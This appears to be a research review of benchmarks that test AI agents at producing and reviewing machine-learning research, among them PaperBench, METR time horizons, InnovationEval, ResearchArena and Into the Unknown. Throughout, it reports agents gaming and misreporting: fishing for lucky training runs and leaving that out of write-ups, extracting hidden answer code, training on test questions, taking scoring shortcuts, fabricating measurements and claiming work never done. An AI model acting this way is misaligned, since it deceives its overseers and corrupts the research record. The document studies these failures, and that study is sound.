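$$\text{share of the human gain} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{baseline}}{\text{authors} - \text{baseline}}$$

Suppose the baseline scores 60, the paper's method 66 and the agent's method 61. The agent gets 92% on the first scale, which divides its score by the paper's score, and 17% on the second, which divides its gain over the baseline by the paper's gain. An agent that left the baseline unchanged would get 91% and 0%, so the second scale is better for measuring invention.

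### Reproducing a published paper

The narrowest tests do not require the agent to have an idea of its own. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce the main results of 20 papers from ICML 2024. The agents had to write all the code themselves and could not look at the original code.

To measure how well agents reproduce papers, Starace and colleagues worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 requirements in total, each of which an attempt either meets or fails. Some concern whether the code implements a particular step, others whether it runs, and others whether the results match the paper's. The requirements form a tree, and each branch's score is a weighted average of the scores of the parts below it. For example, if a branch has two requirements, with weights of 2 and 1, an attempt that meets only the first scores 67% on that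 branch.

An expert would need tens of hours to grade one attempt, so OpenAI's language model o3-mini does the grading. To test this grader, Starace and colleagues had experts grade attempts at five papers and compared their grades with the model's. The model's F1 score was 0.83, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and its grading cost about $66 per paper.

This is good enough to distinguish a strong attempt from a weak one, because random mistakes on hundreds of requirements largely cancel out, though consistent leniency, like that of the AI judge in PeerReview Bench, would not. PaperBench tests the ability to produce research, but the accuracy of its scores depends on the AI reviewer that assigns them.

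The best agent in the original test, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. These models are now far out of date, so their scores are little guide to how well current agents would do.

### Improving a given score

A broader kind of task gives the agent a working program and a score to improve. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, built an early example, RE-Bench, in 2024. Its seven tasks include making code run faster on a graphics processor. People and agents start from the same solution on the same hardware, and can check their score as they work.

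METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained less from extra time.

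People have since largely lost that advantage. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that current models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

PostTrainBench (Rank and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a research project. Agents start with a small language model that has only learned to predict text, and have ten hours and one graphics processor to post-train it, which means training it further so that it can solve problems or follow instructions. Dang and Ngo's $42 project was also post-training. In results from March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23%, while the developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51%. Agents sometimes did better than the developers on a single skill. One agent raised a small Google model to 89% on a test of using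 software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

Neither comparison is quite fair, because the developers had far more computing power and wanted a model that was good at many things. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained.

MLS-Bench (Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can produce a better method, not just a better score. According to Kirgis and colleagues, agents make targeted improvements to known machine learning systems, can edit only a narrow part of the code, and are compared with baselines by human experts. The restriction on editing makes it harder to raise the score by changing something unrelated to the method, such as the amount of training. It also means people have already decided which part of the system is worth improving.

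Researchers can use the same kind of task to measure how much AI helps people. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a training program with help from a randomly assigned model, either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

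### Inventing a method: InnovationEval

InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, is the most demanding of these tests. An agent must invent a training method as good as one that human researchers recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agent has never seen the human method, so it can't succeed by remembering it.

The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model may learn only whether an attempt succeeded. SDPO also gives the model feedback on the attempt, such as an error message, and trains it to answer without that feedback as it would have answered with it.

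Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. This meant coming up with ideas, implementing them, analysing the results and deciding what to try next. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, about 30 times the limit that Dang and Ngo set themselves, and neither could use the internet.

Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only improvements within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

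Both agents nevertheless reported success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Training involves chance, so keeping the best results makes even a useless method appear to help. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-test of Dang and Ngo's work, the untouched starting model's score on AIME24 had a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. Picking its best run out of ten would therefore produce an apparent gain of about seven points.

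The agents' records show both recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up left them out. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that they did little, and barely mentioned the earlier work they were based on. A reader would have found few false statements but drawn the wrong conclusion. The program's score was also misleading, and people had to read the agents' records to correct it.

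Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the task tested whether they could carry out a known idea. Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the published result, so a lack of ideas was not the agents' only problem.

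InnovationEval is strong evidence that these agents could not reliably do this kind of work and that their write-ups need checking. It is weaker evidence about how they compare with people. So far it has used only one hidden method, SDPO, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Many human teams trying to beat a strong baseline also fail, and their attempts rarely become papers. A fairer comparison would give other researchers the same starting code and budget without telling them about SDPO.

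### METR's time horizons

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so METR converts them into human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

To calculate a horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model about eight times on each, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time $t$. One can write the curve as

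$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 8 hours and $b$ is 1, the model has an 89% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 25% on a 24-hour task. A long horizon is therefore compatible with frequent failures on much shorter tasks. It also does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be far less than a person would need.

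In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. In the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The same update warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model can do nearly all of them, small differences in its results produce very large differences in its estimated horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that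 the human times for many of the longest tasks are guesses rather than measurements.

Measuring those times is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Two independent analyses examined how much the human times matter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the difference between individuals could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take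 people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Cheating also makes results uncertain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends mostly on how METR treats the cheating attempts.

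| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded, partly from other benchmarks, that the model had not reached the threshold at which OpenAI's safety rules treat self-improving AI as a critical danger.

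Horizons also depend on the kind of work. OpenAI measured its agents' performance on research tasks inside the company, and they completed 46% of those that take people two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If METR's tasks were typical of that work, a model with a horizon of 11 hours or more should do better. The tasks OpenAI's staff give agents probably come with vaguer instructions than METR's and depend more on knowledge of the company's systems.

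Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

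### Automated weak-to-strong researchers

In one experiment at Anthropic, agents beat human researchers at inventing methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen and colleagues, 2026) concerns a problem in AI alignment. In future, people may have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. To imitate this, researchers train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one and see how much of its ability it can still develop. They measure the share of the performance gap recovered:

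$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained by weak} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, the PGR is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days adapting the best existing methods and achieved a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each starting from a different rough idea, then worked in parallel for five more days. They shared findings on a forum and could send any method to a server that returned its score. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

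The agents' gains carried over only partly to other settings. On two sets of problems the agents had not worked with, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method worked in mathematics but worsened results in coding. When the Anthropic team tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using the company's own training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The team tried only that one method there, so others might have done better.

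The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually right and stopped using the weak model. In a task about judging whether code was correct, another ran the code against tests to get the answer. The team detected and disqualified these entries, but doing so required understanding the problem well enough to see why the shortcuts did not count.

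### Search with a checker, and research without one

A high score on an automatically scored task shows that the agent produced working code that achieved a measured result, which anyone with the same set-up can check. This takes engineering skill, and sometimes the result is valuable in itself. For example, a faster training program saves money regardless of how the agent found it.

The score is weaker evidence about the judgement behind the result, because an agent that is bad at choosing ideas can still succeed by testing many of them. Suppose one idea in 200 would improve a program, and an agent picks ideas at random. If it can test 400 ideas and a checker scores each one correctly, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one improvement. The same agent has a 0.5% chance if it must choose a single idea without a checker. Large searches of this kind can beat people. Kirgis and colleagues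 list several examples, including an automated search for ways to train a small language model quickly, in which agents surpassed the human baseline.

Current agents choose better than that, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal*. But in any task with a checker, someone has already done part of the reviewing by deciding what counts as success and writing a program to check for it. An agent without a checker has to judge for itself whether a result is real, whether it answers the question and whether to abandon the approach. Even with a score to guide them in InnovationEval, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol presented random variation as progress.

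Training probably widens the difference between the two kinds of task, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can reward correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check this way, and noted that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in a later round met the standard for an employee, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

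Researchers can make automatic scores more informative by limiting how often an agent may use the checker, and by testing its final method on new data and larger models, as the Anthropic team did. These precautions help show whether a discovery is real, but not whether the agent could have chosen the question or the measure. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work without a clear check to remain hard to establish.

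## Whole research projects written and reviewed by AI

No program can score an agent's work on an open question, so someone has to read the paper and judge it. Several teams have let AI systems take projects from an idea to a finished manuscript, then had AI reviewers, people or both assess the papers. These studies give the most direct evidence on how producing and reviewing research relate, because they cover both on the same projects.

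### The AI Scientist and its Automated Reviewer

The AI Scientist, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, writes machine learning papers from start to finish. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes how it works. After people name a subfield, the system proposes ideas, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the code, keeps notes on each experiment, and fills in a blank conference template section by section.

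The system also reviews the resulting paper. In its Automated Reviewer, a language model writes five reviews on the NeurIPS form, then, acting as a senior committee member, reads them and decides whether to accept the paper. Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with the real ones at ICLR. One set had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and the model may have learned the decisions on them in training. The other set came from 2025, after the model's training data ended. The figures for human reviewers come from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers.

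| | People, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people, and by balanced accuracy it does. But it accepted half of the papers that ICLR rejected, whereas a human committee rejected half of the papers that the other committee accepted. With these error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 62% of submissions at a conference that accepts 32%, as ICLR did in 2025.

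The higher F1 score is also less impressive than it looks. In the 2025 set, ICLR had accepted 44% of the papers, so a program that accepted every paper would have scored 0.61.

Leniency does the most damage when good papers are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 AI-written papers deserve acceptance. A reviewer with the 2025 error rates would accept 54, and only about 4 of those would be good. The reviewer might do better in practice, because the papers that ICLR rejects include many near misses, and plainly bad papers should be easier to reject.

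Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to score The AI Scientist's papers, which scored higher with newer models and with larger experimental budgets. However, they had validated the reviewer only on papers by people, which doesn't show whether it detects the faults they list as common in the AI papers, such as code that fails to implement the main idea.

### One acceptance at a workshop

With the organisers' consent, Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The other two fell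 short. The team's own researchers judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

This shows that the system can produce a paper that passes a workshop's review, but three attempts give little information about how often it would. With one acceptance in three, the 95% confidence interval for the system's true acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so even if the AI papers had been as good as the typical submission, there would have been a 22% chance of getting no more than one accepted.

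People had also picked the three papers, filtering the system's output at each stage for ideas that suited the workshop, code that worked and correct formatting. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that the system wrote the papers unaided, but people still did part of the reviewing when they chose which outputs were worth submitting.

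Kirgis and colleagues describe a more general weakness of this kind of test. A developer can easily generate and submit many papers, then announce only the acceptances. Lu and colleagues did disclose all three of their submissions and used only one venue. Even an acceptance at a main conference is weak evidence, because a different committee would have rejected about half of the papers that NeurIPS accepted.

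### ResearchArena, with and without the records

Researchers can avoid selective reporting by publishing everything, as the ResearchArena project did. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents short guidelines and had each write three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, from compilers to computer vision. The agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5, all since replaced by newer models. The project released all 117 papers, which cost about $9 each, along with their code and logs.

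Every paper went through three kinds of assessment. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free AI service that scores papers on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, read only the manuscript. The three agents then gave each paper an artifact-aware review, which covers the code, logs and data as well as the paper. Finally, two members of the research team inspected each paper and its files.

For comparison, the Stanford service also scored 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025.

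| Papers | Manuscript-only score | Review recommends acceptance | Artifact-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, accepted | 5.59 | 76% | – |
| ICLR, rejected | 5.34 | 52% | – |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 41% | 4.60 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 13% | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 5% | 3.38 |

Claude Code's papers score as well as the average human submission, which gets 5.42 after weighting by ICLR's acceptance rate. However, the Stanford service's scores barely separate good papers from bad. It scored ICLR's accepted papers only 0.25 points above its rejected ones, while the conference's own reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher.

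The human figure is inflated because ICLR based its decisions largely on those same reviews. A fairer measure of the service's weakness is how often it would score an accepted paper above a rejected one. If its scores follow bell curves, it would do so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The service gives no accept-or-reject verdict, so Zhang and colleagues read every review and recorded whether its wording favoured acceptance. By this measure, Claude Code's papers did worse than the human papers that ICLR had rejected, a difference that the average scores did not show.

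### What the records revealed

The artifact-aware reviewers had instructions to compare every number in a paper's tables with the saved results, check that the logs showed real training runs, and look up the references. They had read-only access to the evidence. They scored all three agents lower than the Stanford service did, by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code, and 0.42 for Codex.

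The records may not explain the whole drop, because the reviewers changed as well. Across all 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. The Stanford average was 4.87, so a panel made up only of Kimi Code would have raised the scores. A proper comparison would have the same reviewer score each paper with and without the records.

The inspection by people is better evidence that the records matter. Inspectors found that 77% of Kimi Code's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 5% of Codex's contradicted their own files, and that 72%, 36% and 8% had faulty references. These categories are broad enough to include a setting that differs between the text and the code, or a real reference with the wrong details. But some cases were fabrication. For a paper on computer vision, Kimi Code wrote target results into its program and added random variation to them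 to produce the "measurements", and no reader could have known this from the manuscript.

AI reviewers with access to a paper's files did not always use them well. Claude Code wrote a study of compilers that claimed to cover 87 benchmark programs, but the study's files supported only 20. The reviewing instructions called for automatic rejection when a paper's numbers did not match its results. The three artifact-aware reviewers still gave this paper an average score of 5.33, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher.

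Codex had a good record on honesty partly because it attempted less. Its papers were often pilot studies with a single small dataset, and the inspectors judged 41% of them too limited to support their conclusions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. With eight much more powerful graphics processors, Codex's average artifact-aware score on the same topics fell slightly.

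### Whether the agents favoured their own papers

Because every agent reviewed every paper, ResearchArena can also show how agents treat their own work.

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

An agent's overall harshness as a reviewer affected scores far more than any bias towards its own papers. Kimi Code gave its own papers lower scores than it gave its rivals' papers, but those scores were still higher than any Codex gave. When only one AI reviewer is used, the choice of reviewer could therefore determine whether a paper is accepted.

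Codex is a possible exception. Claude Code and Kimi Code both scored Claude Code's papers about half a point above Codex's, while Codex scored its own papers a full point above Claude Code's. The table doesn't show whether Codex favoured itself or was the only reviewer to penalise contradictions between papers and files as harshly as the instructions required. In the second case, its own papers deserved to come first.

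The agents also scored their own work as they produced it and revised anything below a threshold. Kimi Code gave its ideas a higher score after every revision, by an average of 3 points, but it still wrote the weakest papers, so its rising scores did not indicate good research.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues used shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot look up the answer. The graders have spent months on the question, while conference reviewers may know little about it.

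The first question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether people can measure, combine and adjust a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The second came from a team at the University of Toronto that wanted a warning system for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The system had to raise an alarm when new data differed so much from the old that the model's accuracy fell, but stay silent when the change was harmless.

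The agent had six days and thousands of dollars, and did all the engineering without help. On the conference's scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the warning-system paper a 1.

The main objections in both reviews are to the reasoning. In the Toronto project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none of them beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In the personality project, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which is close to circular.

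The reviewers found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first attempts. But the personality agent settled on an approach after 5 hours, though it had planned to explore for 42. The Toronto agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours and tried no others, though it had 110 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues note that their design may have encouraged this, because the agent had to hand in a paper and could not report that it had failed.

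### The agents' reviews of their own work

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its final reviews contained most of the experts' main criticisms. The expert on the personality paper objected that the traits looked hand-picked, and the AI reviewer had also called them "hand-picked". On the Toronto paper, it had raised the same objection as Nguyen, that failing with six hand-designed statistics does not establish that nothing works. It had also criticized the unreadable prose.

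The AI reviewer was weaker at ranking the faults. It listed the fatal ones among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. It was also too lenient. Most of its verdicts were "weak reject", while the experts' were "reject" and "strong reject". Kirgis and colleagues suspect that harsher verdicts might have made the agents change course.

The agents answered serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than designing better experiments. Africa, who co-wrote the personality paper, noticed that each time the agent discarded a hypothesis, the next one was narrower and less interesting. The final papers were honest about their limitations, which Nguyen praised, but they had little left to report.

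The agents also handled disagreement between reviewers badly. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts that the other services and the agents' own reviewer rated as poor. Both agents cited its favourable reviews in their final reports. They should have given those reviews very little weight, because the service approves about half of the papers that ICLR rejected.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the Toronto project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex to check whether the problems were specific to the original model or its scaffold. The new agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the original agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Otherwise the outcome was similar. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on exploring hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. Its AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts.

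The study doesn't establish how often agents fail at open-ended research, because it covered only two questions and the graders knew that the papers came from AI. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the experts named specific faults in the papers, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

### The claim of a generator–verifier gap

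Kirgis and colleagues see signs of a generator–verifier gap in these results, since the system could not write an acceptable paper but its reviewer correctly rejected every attempt. They caution that, because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

In the earlier formula for the gap, $(2V - 1) - G$, the chance of producing good work, $G$, is close to 0 here. If the reviewer always prefers good work to bad, $V$ is 1 and the gap is about 1. If it gives every paper the same rejection, all comparisons are ties, $V$ is 0.5 and the gap is about 0. Fifteen rejections of bad drafts are equally likely in either case, so estimating $V$ requires showing the reviewer at least one good paper.

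The overlap between the AI reviewer's criticisms and the experts' is better evidence than the AI reviewer's verdicts, because a reviewer that rejected papers blindly would be unlikely to name the right faults. Still, a reviewer that lists dozens of complaints will get some right, and Kirgis and colleagues could see both sets of criticisms when they matched them. They did not report what share of the AI reviewer's complaints the experts would have endorsed.

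The AI Scientist allows a rough estimate of the gap, because Lu and colleagues tested its Automated Reviewer on papers with known ICLR decisions. Given one paper that ICLR accepted in 2025 and one that it rejected, the reviewer favoured the accepted one 65% of the time, counting ties as half. None of the system's three papers met ICLR's standard, so $G$ is about 0 and the gap is about 0.3. One human committee's decisions predict another's no better than that, so noise in ICLR's decisions probably hides some of the reviewer's skill. This suggests a modest gap in favour of reviewing, but the estimate rests on only three AI papers, and the reviewer was tested on papers written by people.

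### "Into the Unknown"

A larger benchmark from October 2026, *Into the Unknown*, tests newer models against an explicit standard. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas that would extend their own papers. One idea was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its answer fails. The scientists also approved a list of conditions that a successful follow-up paper would have to meet.

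Nine agents attempted all 15 projects. For each project, they received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, and they had no time limit. Whenever an agent stopped, Lee and colleagues restarted it, up to five times, and had it check whether its work was complete.

None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the honesty conditions. In 90 the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper claimed work the agent had not done. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty conditions on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents did not pass them on any paper.

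The score of zero is partly due to strict marking, because a paper fails if it misses a single item. GPT-6 Astra met 98% of the honesty items and 84% of the items specific to each project. Many submissions also failed on paperwork, with 128 lacking required files or records, such as a plan dated before the experiments. But no submission met all the scientists' conditions for success either. When Lee and colleagues allowed papers to miss a tenth of those conditions, 27% of GPT-6 Astra's papers passed.

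The grader was also GPT-6 Astra, which makes this an unplanned test of one model as both author and reviewer. The model knew the conditions when it wrote the papers, had unlimited time and decided when each one was finished, but its separate review still found unmet conditions in all 15 of the papers it had written.

That looks like a generator–verifier gap, but there are other explanations. The grader answered one narrow question at a time, four times over, while the author had to keep track of the whole project. The author may also have known about a fault and not fixed it. Lee and colleagues examined the logs of 64 runs by various agents, and in 34 of them the agent recognised an unmet requirement but reported it as a limitation or continued with a worse solution.

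More often, the agents' checks were too weak. In 58 of the 64 runs, the agent accepted limited evidence that its work was complete, or ignored evidence that it was not. Claude Fable 5, for instance, wrote a program to confirm that all its planned experiments had run. The program took its list of experiments from the script that launched them, which was missing four. It therefore reported 41 out of 41 complete, and Fable 5 relied on it in later checks.

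Lee and colleagues compared the automatic grades with those of the scientists, who read papers by three of the agents without knowing which agent had written each one. The grader agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgements on whether a paper had achieved what they asked for. Where the list of conditions covered a major weakness the scientists raised, the grader agreed with them 80% of the time, including 69% of the time on scientific quality and impact. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method, but the grader had marked the same discussion as substantive. No submission met the scientists' full standard, so this check, like the shadow evaluations, cannot show whether the grader would recognise a success.

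### Criticism before and after the experiments

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested received most of their criticism after they had committed to an approach. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had a research agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol choose its own questions about society or the environment and write five papers, and reported all five. Before the main experiments began, another model, GPT-6 Astra, criticised the agent's five best questions. Claude Opus 5.5 later gave the first draft an artifact-aware review and reran the analysis from the saved records.

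The early criticism changed the design of every study but never changed which question the agent chose. In a project on crop diversity in Switzerland, for example, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its method on the same map, so errors in the map would have gone unnoticed. After the critique, it used farmers' declarations instead.

The later review mostly changed what the papers claimed. One draft reported that a new kind of satellite data helped to match similar wetlands. The reviewer found that scrambled data had helped about as much, and that the agent had not followed a rule it had written for this case. The agent withdrew the claim. Across the five papers, it fully adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings and partly adopted the other 11, mainly by rewriting abstracts and adding results it had planned to report but left out.

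This suggests that the timing of criticism affects what an agent does with it. Changing the plan is easy before the experiments are run, but afterwards the easiest fix is to add a caveat. The evidence is limited, because there were only five papers and no comparison with a version of the system that lacked the early critique. Two other AI reviewers, who saw only the final papers, rated them at or near workshop level, but Fujimura did not compare those ratings with human ones.

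### An experiment that would separate the explanations

When an AI system's reviewer keeps rejecting the system's own papers, it may be able to tell good research from bad, or it may reject every paper it sees or mark down papers that read as if an AI wrote them. To find out which, researchers could collect good and bad unpublished papers on the same questions, some by the system being tested and the rest by people and other systems. Another model would rewrite them all in one style to hide who wrote them. The system would then review each paper in a fresh session, and researchers would score its reviews against the judgments of experts who also did not know who wrote the papers.

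A reviewer that rejects everything would do no better than chance at picking the good paper from a pair. About 30 independent pairs would be enough to distinguish it from a reviewer that picks correctly three times out of four. A system that favours its own work would rate its own papers higher than other systems' papers that the experts considered equally good, so checking for this pattern would settle the question about Codex. Testing the same reviewer with and without the code and logs would measure what artifact-aware review adds.

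Good papers by AI are hard to find. If all the good papers came from people and all the bad ones from AI, a system could score perfectly by detecting AI authorship, and rewriting the papers might not remove every clue to who wrote them. The set would therefore also need many bad papers by people, such as rejected submissions or sound studies with a crucial control removed.

Researchers could then test whether the system can fix the faults it finds. They would return each of its bad papers with one of three reviews, chosen at random: its own full review, its own review cut down to the most serious fault, or an expert's review. The system would then have time and money to redo the work, and experts would grade the new version blind. If the shortened review led to better experiments, the system's main problem would be setting priorities. If even the expert's review led the system only to add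 caveats, a better reviewer would not be enough to improve its research.

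## What the two abilities mean for judging risk

An AI system that does research could speed up AI development, help people make AI safe, or fill the research record with errors that nobody notices. How much it does each of these depends on how well it produces and reviews research.

### Four combinations of strong and weak

| Production | Review | Speed of AI development | Help with safety research | Undetected error |
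|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Fastest | Large | Fewer errors, but people may stop looking for the rest |
| Strong | Weak | Fast where a program can check results | A lot of work of uncertain value | Highest |
| Weak | Strong | Small at first, but could rise quickly | Good for checking people's work | Lowest |
| Weak | Weak | Small | Small | Low, unless people trust the output anyway |

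Most of these entries are inferences. The main exception is the entry on strong production and weak review. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues in detail that this combination leads to undetected errors.

A system that was strong at both would speed up AI development the most, because checking would no longer hold up the rest of the work. Suppose a team spends a fifth of its time on reviewing, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. The team's overall speed-up is

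$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

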